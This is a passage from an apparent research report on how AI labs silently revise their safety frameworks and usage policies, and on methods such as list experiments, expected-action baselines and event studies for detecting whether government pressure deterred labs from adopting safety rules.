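The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes. On the strict reading, which treats changes the developer mentioned only vaguely as silent, 252 were silent (64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 69%). On the lenient reading, which does not count those changes as silent, 118 were (30%).

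Both rates depend on how many separate commitments the coder divides the text into. If a lab announces that it has loosened a whole section without giving details, splitting that section into ten commitments produces more silent changes than splitting it into three. When Zhu recalculated with whole sections as the unit, the rates fell to 49% and 20%. Percentages from studies that divide their texts differently are not comparable.

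The length of an account made little difference. Itemised changelogs did slightly better than prose announcements, leaving 61% of changes silent on the strict reading against 70%, but with eight revisions that gap could be chance. Developers who listed more separate items tended to leave fewer changes silent. Redlines did best, almost by definition. Zhu checked one in full, for Anthropic's version 3.1, and found that it marked all five material changes. The changelog and version history published alongside it left two of the five silent on the strict reading. The redline marked those two changes but did not show whether they strengthened or weakened the commitments.

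Developers materially changed 306 existing commitments, of which they weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%). They also added 173 commitments, including 57 from Meta. If these additions are counted as material changes, the 230 make up just under half of the total.

Zhu also found that weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings, at 70% against 52% on the strict reading. The difference went the same way in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first is that people who write changelogs may record only the changes they intended and overlook the rest, but that would not make weakenings harder to see than strengthenings. The second is that organisations may advertise what looks good to outsiders and say less about what they loosen. Zhu thinks the results fit the second explanation, but does not infer that anyone meant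 to hide anything.

The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than the headline result suggests. On the lenient reading, which counts a change as silent only if the developer didn't mention it at all, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. The difference is therefore mostly in how clearly developers described the changes they did mention. Much of it also comes from Google DeepMind, which clearly announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings but none of its 23 weakenings. Without Google DeepMind's two revisions, by Zhu's counts, 65% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings were not clearly announced.

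### How far to trust the coding

A Claude model did the first pass of coding, following Zhu's written codebook. Zhu, the only human coder, then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the remaining 466 after a sample of 45 produced one correction.

Three new runs of the same model recoded every row. They agreed well with one another but labelled far more changes "partially announced" than Zhu had. Zhu re-examined all 249 rows on which any run disagreed, had new model instances code those rows without seeing the earlier answers, and resolved the remaining disagreements. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, a drop worth mentioning whenever the lenient rate is quoted.

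As a last check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Both models scored 0.92 against Zhu's codes on whether a commitment had been strengthened, weakened or left alone. They scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced the change, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff treats as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The strict rate and the finding that weakenings are announced less openly both depend on that distinction.

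Models from one family may also misread a passage in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people would be. Anthropic makes all of these models, and 165 of the 392 changes came from its revisions. Zhu wrote the codebook, held the hypothesis and settled the disputes, although the corrections mostly lowered the rates. Having two people code the published sample of 50 would take little work and would address the study's biggest weakness.

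These figures measure whether commitments got stronger or weaker and how visible the changes were, not why a lab made them. A high silent revision rate is not a sign of pressure, because a lab that gives in to a government might keep quiet to avoid a fight with its staff, or it might advertise the change to please the officials who asked for it.

The figures on how often changes weakened commitments are useful to a study of political pressure mainly as a baseline. Among existing commitments that developers materially changed, 78% became weaker in revisions published before 2026 and 72% in later ones. OpenAI weakened 30 of the 32 it changed in April 2025, months before the Pentagon awarded its contracts. If a lab mostly weakened the commitments it revised after February 2026, that would not by itself be evidence of pressure, because labs were already doing this. Zhu also studied only safety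 frameworks, not the usage policies and contracts at issue in the Pentagon dispute.

### Promises that move, blur or disappear from view

Some changes are hard to code even with good rules. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to develop plans for auditing its security programme, and it expected these plans to include regular testing by well-known outside experts. Version 3.0 dropped the passage. A less detailed version remains in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, where Anthropic writes that controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Zhu coded the commitment as relocated and the change as silent, because Anthropic did not connect the two documents when it explained version 3.0.

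This promise is now worded more loosely, but it isn't clear whether it binds Anthropic less, because Anthropic's website describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and the compliance framework as its means of complying with SB 53, California's law on AI transparency. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. A coder should therefore record the wording and the legal force separately. The record is also incomplete. Anthropic withdrew the first three versions of the compliance framework from the portal that hosted them, so Zhu had to compare a policy from February 2026 with a companion document from July.

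A vaguer threshold is hard to classify because it may prove stricter or looser in use. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for AI that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0 the company wrote only "has been used" and "from historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu coded this as a partially announced weakening and stressed the loss of the number. Under Zhu's own rule, though, "e.g. 2x" was only an illustration. The better reasons for the code are that DeepMind removed the dates that fixed the baseline, and that it dropped "can", so a capability nobody has used yet no longer meets the definition.

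In December 2025 xAI promised to deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. By June 2026 the company had replaced that limit with general criteria for acceptable risk. An outsider could have checked the old promise by running the test, but can't check the new one, so it makes sense to code such changes as weakenings. Half is a lenient limit, though, and the new criteria could be tougher in practice, so it also makes sense to flag these changes so that a later analysis can leave them out.

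Labs also replace text without changing the version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, and most only corrected spelling, links or layout. But in March 2025, Meta uploaded a new file under the label of its February framework. It had deleted the words "match or" from the passage defining which models the framework covers, so the definition no longer included models that only equalled the most capable ones. In the same file, Meta also reworded the condition for withholding a model. A researcher who downloaded each numbered version once would have missed both changes.

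In March 2025 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policy pages, noticed that Anthropic had deleted from its website the commitments it made to the Biden White House in July 2023. The eight commitments covered matters such as safety testing, information sharing and research on societal risks (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). They remained in force after the Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on X that the deletion "isn't a change in substance", that the company still followed the commitments, and that it was working on a fix. People of Color in Tech reported the exchange in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

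The timing fits anticipatory compliance, which means yielding to a demand before anyone has made it. A new president was undoing his predecessor's AI policy, and other companies were removing language about diversity from their sites. But Anthropic left up its commitments on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, which also came from the Biden White House. A company trying to hide its ties to Biden would probably have deleted those too.

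The most accurate code is that Anthropic took the commitment off its page but did not drop it. The original promise was in a White House document that Anthropic could not edit, and the company publicly said the promise still applied. It is harder to decide whether the removal was silent. Anthropic gave no notice beforehand, and Zhu's rules exclude comments that employees make in a personal capacity, but a co-founder who writes "we" in reply to a watchdog is arguably speaking for the company. Anthropic now links archived copies of the page for each half-year since January 2025, but these could easily miss a deletion reversed within weeks.

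### Scores and trackers

Many organisations score AI companies on safety, but a total score is a poor guide to changes in a lab's commitments, because the lab can weaken one commitment, strengthen another and keep the same total. Stelling and colleagues graded the same twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores show how much each framework promised on the day of grading, and Anthropic released version 3.0 of its framework while the team was still writing.

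Two developers, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. Rereading a revised framework can reveal a weakened commitment. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it had promised only that it "may" give outside testers and government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues lowered several of xAI's scores as a result, and could identify the sentences responsible. They also pointed out that, without a changelog, outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab has learned something or backed down.

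The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than written promises. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports and a survey that four of the companies did not answer. The Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that Anthropic came first with a C+. The reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts".

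That finding is about change and broadly agrees with Zhu's. But the index's grades can't show such a change, since a grade may fall because of a company's conduct or a lack of disclosure while its promises stay the same. A ranking may fall because a rival improved. Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. They may still be right about the pause commitments, but anyone using the claim should check it against the old and new versions of the commitments.

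The Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower logs edits to companies' policy pages, including unannounced ones. It spots changes quickly, as it did in March 2025. Zhu notes that it has no defined measure and no test of reliability, so counting its entries would not give a rate.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a comparison of the frameworks that helps establish which version was current. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine elements and the developers that include each. For example, eight of the twelve developers had conditions for halting development, and nine had conditions for halting deployment. The table shows only whether an element is present, so a lab could replace a firm promise to halt with a statement that it might consider halting, and its entry could stay the same.

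### What the law requires when a lab revises its framework

Until recently, labs could revise their frameworks without telling anyone, but California and the European Union now require some explanation. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer that makes a "material modification", which the law does not define, must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days.

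The EU's rules are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which a developer can sign to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories must review their frameworks at least every twelve months. When they update a framework, they must attach a changelog describing how and why it changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

Neither set of rules requires developers to list every commitment they change. A developer can comply by writing that it has made its safeguard requirements more flexible and explaining why, which leaves readers to work out which commitments it loosened. In Zhu's figures, the strict silent revision rate was 60% across the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% across the five after it, but eight revisions are far too few to judge the law. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction.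 A redline would satisfy most of that requirement automatically, but a lab could still hide a few important edits among hundreds of trivial ones.

These rules can also change the commitments themselves. Microsoft went from discussing its framework every six months to once a year, the EU Code's minimum, and cited regulatory obligations as the reason. If that explanation is right, a rule meant to make labs more careful led Microsoft to weaken a voluntary commitment.

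### What is missing for usage policies

The legal duties apply to frameworks for catastrophic risk, so neither set of rules requires a lab to justify deleting a ban on surveillance from its usage policy. No equivalent of Zhu's coded data exists for usage policies.

Researchers can look for unannounced changes in existing archives. Open Terms Archive, a project that records online services' terms, has captured 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since 11 November 2025. An older volunteer collection in the same archive covers 48 services from September 2023 to December 2025, so together they span the whole Pentagon dispute. Both mainly record the terms that apply in the European Union, however, and a lab could publish different terms for American customers. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab runs another archive, a website called Transparency Hub, which is unrelated to Anthropic's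 page of the same name. According to ASML (2026), the site automatically detects and stores updated company policies and lets users compare versions.

Commercial trackers are less useful for this purpose. ConductAtlas began monitoring OpenAI's usage policies only on 11 May 2026, after the most important weeks of the dispute, and it charges for side-by-side comparisons. Its *Policy Drift Analysis* counts a change as negative if it is bad for consumers, so it might miss a change that lets a military customer use a model in weapons.

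Zhu's codebook would need changes to work on a usage policy. It counts a sentence as a commitment only if the company is the subject, but labs address most of their usage rules to customers ("do not use our services to..."). Applied literally, the codebook would discard nearly every prohibition that the Pentagon wanted removed. A revised version should treat each ban as a promise by the lab not to allow that use, and record which customers are exempt and whether the lab keeps the right to enforce the ban. Klyman's inventory of prohibited uses would be a good starting list of categories.

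The coder also needs to find out how the lab told its users about a change. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) sorts social media policy changes by how much notice the company gave, which channel it used, and whether users could refuse. In October 2025, for example, YouTube removed colloidal silver, a substance sold as a remedy, from its list of harmful substances without notice. The study covers only four platforms, but its categories would need little change to fit a lab's usage policy.

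Text comparison can't detect when a lab keeps its wording but enforces it differently. Some of those changes may appear in what a model refuses to do, which *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracks over time.

Anthropic's restructured usage policy, effective 12 November 2026, would make a good first test. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* flagged the revision and rated the change "medium", but a researcher cannot tell from that rating whether the clauses on surveillance and weapons were left unchanged. To find out, the researcher would need the old and new texts, the company's announcement, and a coder who does not know which government demands came before the revision.

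## Deterred behaviour: how to detect what did not happen

If a lab drafts a ban and then withholds it because it worries about how the Pentagon would react, comparing published versions of its usage policy won't reveal the ban. To find out whether pressure had that effect, a researcher needs evidence about something the lab didn't do.

Deterred behaviour is an action that someone would have taken but for an expected penalty. To judge whether a lab was deterred from publishing a ban, imagine the same lab in the same month, with the same staff and evidence about its models, but no reason to expect punishment from the government. If that lab would have published the ban, the threat of punishment deterred it. Otherwise, the ban's absence has another cause.

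### Other reasons for doing nothing

A lab may simply have changed its mind. Amodei defended Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons mainly by arguing that today's models are too unreliable, so Anthropic could drop the ban because of better test results rather than fear. A lab may also have lost interest, perhaps because the employee who wrote a proposal left or a product launch took up the team's time.

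A lab's behaviour after the threat recedes can help show whether it was deterred. A deterred lab has a reason to return to its plan, while a lab that changed its mind or lost interest does not. The Anthropic dispute was a poor test of this because only thirteen days passed between Judge Lin's suspension of some measures and the D.C. Circuit's refusal to suspend the rest, and few companies would revive a shelved policy that quickly.

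Obedience to law is harder to separate from deterrence, because people often obey laws to avoid penalties. The usual solution is to ask whether what they avoided doing was lawful. A chilling effect is the deterrence of lawful behaviour by government action. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, traces the idea to American court cases of the 1950s and 1960s about anti-communist measures, and describes two accounts of how it works. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, stressed fear of punishment and uncertainty about how a legal case would end. Daniel Solove, a privacy law scholar, added less definite risks, such as officials labelling someone a troublemaker.

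Both accounts could apply to an AI lab. Its lawyers might fear a supply-chain designation while its sales staff fear losing nervous customers. A court victory could reassure the lawyers without reassuring the customers.

Anticipatory compliance, or yielding before anyone makes a demand, usually follows someone else's punishment. A lab might delete an existing ban or decide not to publish a new one, and an archive of policies will show only the deletion. Whether a change counts as anticipatory also depends on when the demand became binding. A vendor that removed refusals from its model after reading the GSA's draft clause of March 2026, before the clause bound anybody, was complying in advance, while a vendor that removes them because a signed contract requires it is obeying the contract.

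### Successful threats leave few traces

Suppose a government threatens ten labs. Eight yield in private, and the government punishes the two that refuse. An observer who learns only of the punishments will record two threats and two refusals and conclude that pressure never works, even though it seems to have worked in eight of the ten cases.

Let *y* be the share of threatened labs that yield, and *v* the share of those concessions that outsiders discover. If every refusal becomes public, then:

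apparent success rate = *yv* / (*yv* + 1 − *y*)

| Concessions discovered | Episodes on record | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 2 | 0% |
| 2 of 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 of 8 | 6 | 67% |
| 8 of 8 | 10 | 80% |

The observer's answer therefore depends heavily on how many concessions leak. Even the 80% is only the share of labs that did what the government wanted. If three of the eight had already decided to drop the commitment, the threats changed the behaviour of five of the ten labs. And if several labs outside the ten softened their policies after seeing the punishments, a count of threatened labs would not include that effect.

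Political scientists met this problem in research on economic sanctions, which often seemed to fail. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that a country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has reason to concede before they start. Most successful coercion should therefore end at the threat, and the sanctions that governments do impose should fall mainly on countries that have already decided to endure them. In his data, many attempts ended before any sanctions were imposed, and these produced significantly larger concessions than the attempts in which sanctions followed.

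The details of Anthropic's private concessions to the military became public only because the talks failed and ended in a lawsuit. If the company had also given up its last two bans, nobody would have sued, and outsiders might have seen only a contract renewal.

US law firms are a better-recorded example. In March and April 2025, President Trump issued executive orders against five large firms, restricting their lawyers' access to federal buildings and putting their clients' government contracts at risk. Four firms sued, and federal district judges struck down all four orders. The fifth, Paul Weiss, made a deal with the administration, and eight other firms then made deals before any order named them. The nine together promised about $940 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported or accepted. Counting only the orders gives one concession in five cases, while including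 the eight early deals gives nine in thirteen.

The deals were public, unlike most of the concessions in the ten-lab example, but they don't show which clients the firms turned away. Total hours of free legal work would be a misleading measure, because a firm could fulfil a large pledge to veterans while refusing every case against the federal government. Court records would be more useful, because a researcher could count how often each firm appeared for clients challenging federal policy, before and after the orders, and compare that count with its free work in cases the administration had no stake in. Even then, a fall in appearances could mean that clients had stopped asking.

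Selection also affects which disputes begin. Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) examines threats between states, where some researchers had found almost no clear case of a deterrent threat working during a crisis. The paper argues that challengers consider the defender's resolve before starting a crisis. When a defender is obviously willing to fight, only a very determined challenger will go ahead, and a further threat is unlikely to stop it. Threats made during a crisis therefore tend to fail in the cases where they are most credible.

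Public clashes between AI labs and governments could also make threats look weaker than they are. Any lab that publishes a new ban on military surveillance after March 2026 knows how Anthropic was punished, so it is probably prepared to lose government business. If the Pentagon threatens it and it refuses to back down, the refusal will look like evidence that threats are weak. But the earlier punishment may have kept several less determined labs from publishing a ban at all. Fearon warns of this bias wherever the people whose choices create a case also influence its outcome, which is true of nearly every such clash.

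Adding threats to the dataset reduces the bias, and sanctions researchers have since built a dataset that includes them. A similar dataset for AI labs would record demands even when no punishment followed. It would still miss private threats, so researchers would also have to look for the effects of those threats.

### Listing what each lab was expected to do

A missing action is easier to notice if someone predicted it. Before an episode begins, or at least before looking at what the labs did, a researcher can list the actions expected of each lab over the next six or twelve months, and later count those that did not happen. The researcher should deposit a dated copy of the list, because it is too easy to decide in hindsight that a lab "should" have spoken up.

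Each entry needs a stated reason. The reason may be a deadline, such as the twelve-month reviews that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have committed to. It may also be an announced plan or a habit, such as a lab having published outside test results with each of its last five models. Official consultations can provide reasons too. When the GSA circulated its draft clause, a researcher could have listed the labs that usually comment on procurement rules before checking which ones commented this time.

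The researcher then gives each action a probability, *p*, based on what labs did in earlier periods. The expected number of actions is the sum of these probabilities. If the actions are independent, the standard deviation of the number of actions is the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*). The table gives an invented example with twelve labs.

| Expected action | Chance per lab | Expected from 12 labs | Appeared |
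|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled policy update | 0.9 | 10.8 | 10 |
| New restriction on surveillance or weapons | 0.3 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Public comment on a draft government rule | 0.5 | 6.0 | 3 |
| Outside test published with a new model | 0.8 | 9.6 | 9 |
| **Total** | | **30.0** | **22** |

There were eight fewer actions than expected. The standard deviation is 2.9, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Nearly all of the shortfall is in new restrictions and public comments, the two actions most likely to annoy the government. A general slowdown would also have reduced policy updates and outside tests.

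The result depends on how accurate the assumed probabilities are. If each lab had a 30% chance of adding a restriction on surveillance or weapons, the chance that none of the twelve would do so is 0.7¹², or 1.4%. If each had a 10% chance, the figure rises to 28%, and finding no new restrictions is very weak evidence of deterrence. The 10% assumption is probably more realistic, since few of the policies that Klyman coded in 2024 had either kind of ban. Twelve labs are too few to provide convincing statistical evidence that pressure suppressed something they rarely did anyway.

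The real margin of error is also wider than the formula gives, because labs don't act independently. They watch one another, and a new law can delay all their updates in the same month.

"Missing" also needs more than one code, because a lab might publish an expected restriction late, publish a weaker version, or send its comment through a trade association. A lab that uses a trade association keeps its position but avoids being named, and a coder who checked only the lab's own website would wrongly record silence.

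### Comparing sensitive topics with similar ones

A researcher can look for deterrence by comparing topics close to the threat with similar topics further away. For example, a lack of new restrictions on surveillance is stronger evidence of deterrence if the labs kept adding restrictions on fraud. The best-known studies to use this method cover what ordinary people read and searched for after June 2013, when newspapers published Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA).

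Penney matched terrorism keywords to 48 English Wikipedia articles. The keywords, including "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", came from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He counted the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totalled about 81 million. To check that the topics were sensitive, he asked 415 online workers to rate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average rating was 2.62.

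Average monthly views were 19.5% lower after the leaks. Penney then fitted one trend to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, and estimated an immediate drop of more than 30%. Views of the article on Hamas had risen sharply during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the immediate drop was just under 25%, and monthly views, which had been rising by about 41,000 each month before June 2013, fell by about 26,000 each month afterwards.

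English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15% of its views that June. Penney argued that even if this general decline explained 15 percentage points of the fall in views of the terrorism articles, another 10 points would remain. He then compared the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles with articles on related subjects.

| Articles | Estimated immediate change, June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
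|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, 30 most sensitive | −26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies, without outliers | −19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and power grids | −2% | No |

These comparisons are weaker evidence of a chilling effect than the labels "yes" and "no" suggest. The terrorism articles fell by only seven percentage points more than the domestic security articles. Penney fitted a separate model to each group, and a significant result in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ. His case is stronger after he corrects for the tendency of each month's readership to resemble the previous month's, which widens the gap to a fall of 25% for terrorism and 7% for domestic security.

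The view counts have a weakness too. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) noted that Penney's article data covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. His figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms, so the move to phones could make the terrorism articles seem to decline while the site as a whole grew. But it would have affected the infrastructure articles as well, and they showed no sudden drop in June, so it explains the long decline better than the immediate fall.

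Penney acknowledged that his data ended in August 2014 and that readers might have found the same information elsewhere. In data extended to 2019, the growth rate appears to return to roughly its pre-leak level, although Wikipedia's counting system changed in between and some early data are missing. This evidence makes an immediate chilling effect plausible but only weakly supports a permanent one.

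Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, examined weekly Google searches during 2013 for 282 terms in the United States and ten of its largest trading partners. The terms came from the Homeland Security list, Google's most popular searches and a list of personally embarrassing subjects. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated one term on measures that included how likely it was to get them into trouble with the government or with a friend.

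Searches for terms that raters thought could cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10% after the leaks. (Penney quotes 5%, apparently from another version of the paper.) In the United States, terms rated above average for government trouble fell by 3.3 points on Google's index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averaged 13 across the dataset. The result held in an analysis of only the five weeks before and after the leaks, and after controlling for the number of news stories about Snowden and the NSA. The same analysis with a false date in June 2012 showed no effect, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely.

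The statistician Thomas Lumley raised a good objection to an early version of the search research. In *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), he pointed out that searches for other private subjects had fallen too. He wrote that either something else had caused the decline or people were worried about the NSA seeing their searches for pornography. The 2015 version partly resolves this objection. When Marthews and Tucker considered both ratings together, American searches fell for terms linked to trouble with the government but not significantly for terms linked to trouble with a friend. In the other ten countries, both kinds fell, so Lumley's objection still applies there.

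This rating method would work well for AI policies. A researcher could give independent raters every clause in the labs' usage policies, with the company names removed, and ask how likely each clause was to cause trouble with the current US government. The raters should not know which clauses later changed. If pressure mattered, labs should have weakened high-scoring clauses more often than low-scoring ones, and added fewer new high-scoring clauses than low-scoring ones. Raters would probably put mass surveillance and autonomous weapons near the top and spam near the bottom. The ratings would be most informative for clauses in the middle, such as those on policing or election campaigns, because a researcher sorting clauses by hand could easily put these in whichever group supported the hypothesis.

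The comparison would understate the effect if a threat also changed the distant topics. A lab that is afraid to publish any new policy will delay its rules on spam along with its rules on weapons. The two groups will then look alike, even though the threat delayed both. The list of expected actions would still reveal the effect, because the whole update would be missing.

### Tobacco laws and other people's lawsuits

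Governments that have faced threats are a closer comparison for AI labs than millions of web readers deciding alone, because a lab is also an organisation with lawyers. More than three thousand international investment agreements let foreign companies take a government to an arbitration tribunal if its laws harm their investments. Critics believe that governments delay or abandon public-interest laws to avoid such claims, an effect they call regulatory chill.

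The tobacco company Philip Morris brought claims against Australia over plain cigarette packaging and against Uruguay over other packaging rules, and lost both. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *After Philipp Morris II the regulatory chill argument failed yet again* (2016) took Uruguay's win as evidence against regulatory chill, since the country kept its law and would probably recover its legal costs.

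A list of arbitration cases would include Australia and Uruguay, which went ahead with their tobacco packaging laws, but not governments that waited to see what happened to those two. *The Social Cost of International Investment Agreements* (2018), which examined tobacco disputes in Australia and Latin America, describes countries that delayed or weakened packaging laws for fear of arbitration. By some accounts, South Africa also held back a plain packaging rule while the Australian cases were undecided.

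The political scientist Carolina Moehlecke compared anti-smoking rules that companies had formally challenged with related ones that nobody had challenged. Her 2019 research, summarised in PoliSciData's *Investment Disputes Hit Anti-Smoking Rules*, found that disputes delayed the adoption of two kinds of challenged rule, while the unchallenged ones went ahead as usual. Both rich and poor countries delayed, though not always over the same policy.

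The unaffected policies make other explanations less likely. If governments had lost interest in smoking or run short of money, work on the unchallenged rules should have slowed too. The result also suggests that organisations with legal advice respond to a fairly precise threat rather than retreating from the whole subject. But regulatory chill is not universal. Countries that faced investor claims between 1990 and 2017 show no sign of an overall slowdown in environmental regulation.

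If AI labs behave the same way, they should have hesitated over the subjects of the Pentagon dispute while continuing their work on biological risks or child safety. The tobacco cases also show that deterrence may only delay a policy. A researcher who checks for the expected actions once, after six months, could mistake a postponed policy for an abandoned one. Labs might also stay cautious for as long as Anthropic's case is open, whatever the courts decide.

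### Asking staff without exposing them

Asking the employees who know why a lab shelved a proposal is risky for them and gives the researcher unreliable answers. One employee may deny that the lab gave in, out of loyalty or because of a confidentiality agreement, while another who dislikes the government may blame it for a decision with several causes. Penney quotes Solove on a similar difficulty in court: anyone could establish a chilling effect if judges simply believed everyone who claimed to have been chilled, but better evidence often cannot exist.

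A list experiment gives respondents some cover. The researcher randomly divides them into two groups and asks how many statements on a list are true, without asking which. The control group might see these four:

- My team missed an internal deadline this year.
- My team hired someone from a competitor.
- My team rewrote one of its safety tests.
- My team postponed a release for technical reasons.

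The treatment group sees the same four statements plus a fifth: "My team dropped or softened a proposed safety rule because of how a government might react." Someone who answers "three" does not reveal whether the fifth statement is one of them.

Because the researcher assigned the groups at random, they should give the same average answer to the first four statements. Any difference comes from the fifth:

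estimated share = average count in the treatment group − average count in the control group

If the averages are 2.2 and 1.9, an estimated 30% of respondents would say yes to the sensitive statement. The standard error is √(*s*ₜ²/*n*ₜ + *s*꜀²/*n*꜀), where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers in each group and *n* is the number of people in it.

The method assumes that adding the fifth statement doesn't change how people answer the other four, and that they count honestly. It also doesn't protect someone for whom all five statements are true, because answering "five" reveals that every statement is true. The ordinary statements should therefore rarely all be true of the same team.

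The main obstacle is getting enough respondents, because counting the ordinary statements adds a lot of random variation to the answers. With a standard deviation of 1 in each group and 400 respondents split evenly, an estimate of 30% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 50%. If a lab has only 40 people close enough to policy decisions to know, the interval runs from below zero to 92%, so the survey would be practically useless. Narrowing the interval to ten points either way would take about 1,540 respondents, compared with about 80 for a direct question that everyone answered truthfully.

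Pooling responses from forty well-placed people at each of twelve labs would reduce the margin of error, but it would still be too wide, at about 18 percentage points, even if all 480 replied. The pooled figure also would not show which labs had yielded to political pressure. A low response rate would widen the margin further, and could bias the estimate if the most frightened employees ignored the invitation.

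Even with a large sample, the result would be hard to interpret, because it estimates how many people report having seen a deterred proposal, not how many proposals there were. If twelve colleagues attended a meeting where one proposed ban was dropped, all twelve could truthfully say yes. For a small lab, confidential interviews with a few people in different positions would produce more useful evidence, especially if they could date the proposal and report the reason managers gave for dropping it.

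### From millions of readers to a dozen labs

A dataset can contain less evidence than its size suggests. Marthews and Tucker had 161,876 observations, but these were repeated measurements of 282 terms, and their standard errors allowed for that. A researcher who splits twelve labs' policies into a thousand clauses still has only twelve companies making decisions. One legal department could change fifty clauses at once, and those changes should count as roughly one decision.

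Small samples also give unusual cases more influence. In Penney's data, a single article out of 48 determined whether the long-term trend seemed to reverse. With twelve labs, the result could depend on whether researchers include Anthropic, which was the direct target and publicly refused. They should include Anthropic when studying how labs respond to threats, but exclude it when estimating how its punishment affected the other labs.

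The size of the effect also does not carry over from readers to labs. A reader who avoids an article on dirty bombs loses very little, so even a faint worry may be enough to deter them. A lab that abandons a safety rule may lose employees or customers who cared about it, which gives it a reason to resist. On the other hand, a lab with government contracts has far more to fear than someone browsing Wikipedia, and officials may threaten it by name. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, a later survey by Penney, presented people with hypothetical situations and found the strongest effects for government surveillance and for legal notices sent to them personally. If companies react similarly, a warning addressed to one lab should affect it more than a general memorandum to all vendors. This is still a guess, because people may not act the way they predict in a survey.

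With only a dozen labs, failing to detect missing actions is weak evidence that pressure had no effect. Suppose four labs had planned new limits on surveillance and fear of the government stopped two of them. A researcher would see two new limits where past behaviour suggested three or four, and could not distinguish that shortfall from chance. A dated draft of one of the missing policies, with an email explaining why the lab dropped it, would be stronger evidence than the count.

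## Event studies: comparing labs before and after a threat

An event study compares what labs did before a threat with what the same labs did afterwards, and often with what similar labs did over the same months. It relies on records, whereas a list of expected actions depends on someone's forecast of what labs would have done without the threat. Economists developed the method to measure how news changes a company's value.

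### How the method works on share prices

*Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) explains that share prices let researchers measure an event's effect on a company within days, instead of waiting years to see its profits. If investors are rational, they reprice the company as soon as they learn something that affects its future profits.

The researcher first picks an event window, the few days in which the news should have affected the price. The next step is to estimate the expected return, which is what the share would have earned in that window without the event. A common way is to work out how the share usually moves with the whole market and assume that it would have gone on doing so. The abnormal return is the difference between the actual and the expected return:

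*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ)

*R* is the share's return on a given day and *R*ₘ is the market's. The researcher uses data from before the event to estimate *α* and *β*, which describe the usual relationship between the two returns.

A hypothetical company worth $40 billion has an *α* of zero and a *β* of 1.2. A minister threatens it on a day when the market rises 0.5%, so its shares would normally rise 0.6%. They fall 2.4%, an abnormal return of −3.0%. The next day the market falls 1.0%, so the shares would normally fall 1.2%. They fall 1.7%, an abnormal return of −0.5%. The cumulative abnormal return is −3.5%, or a loss of $1.4 billion.

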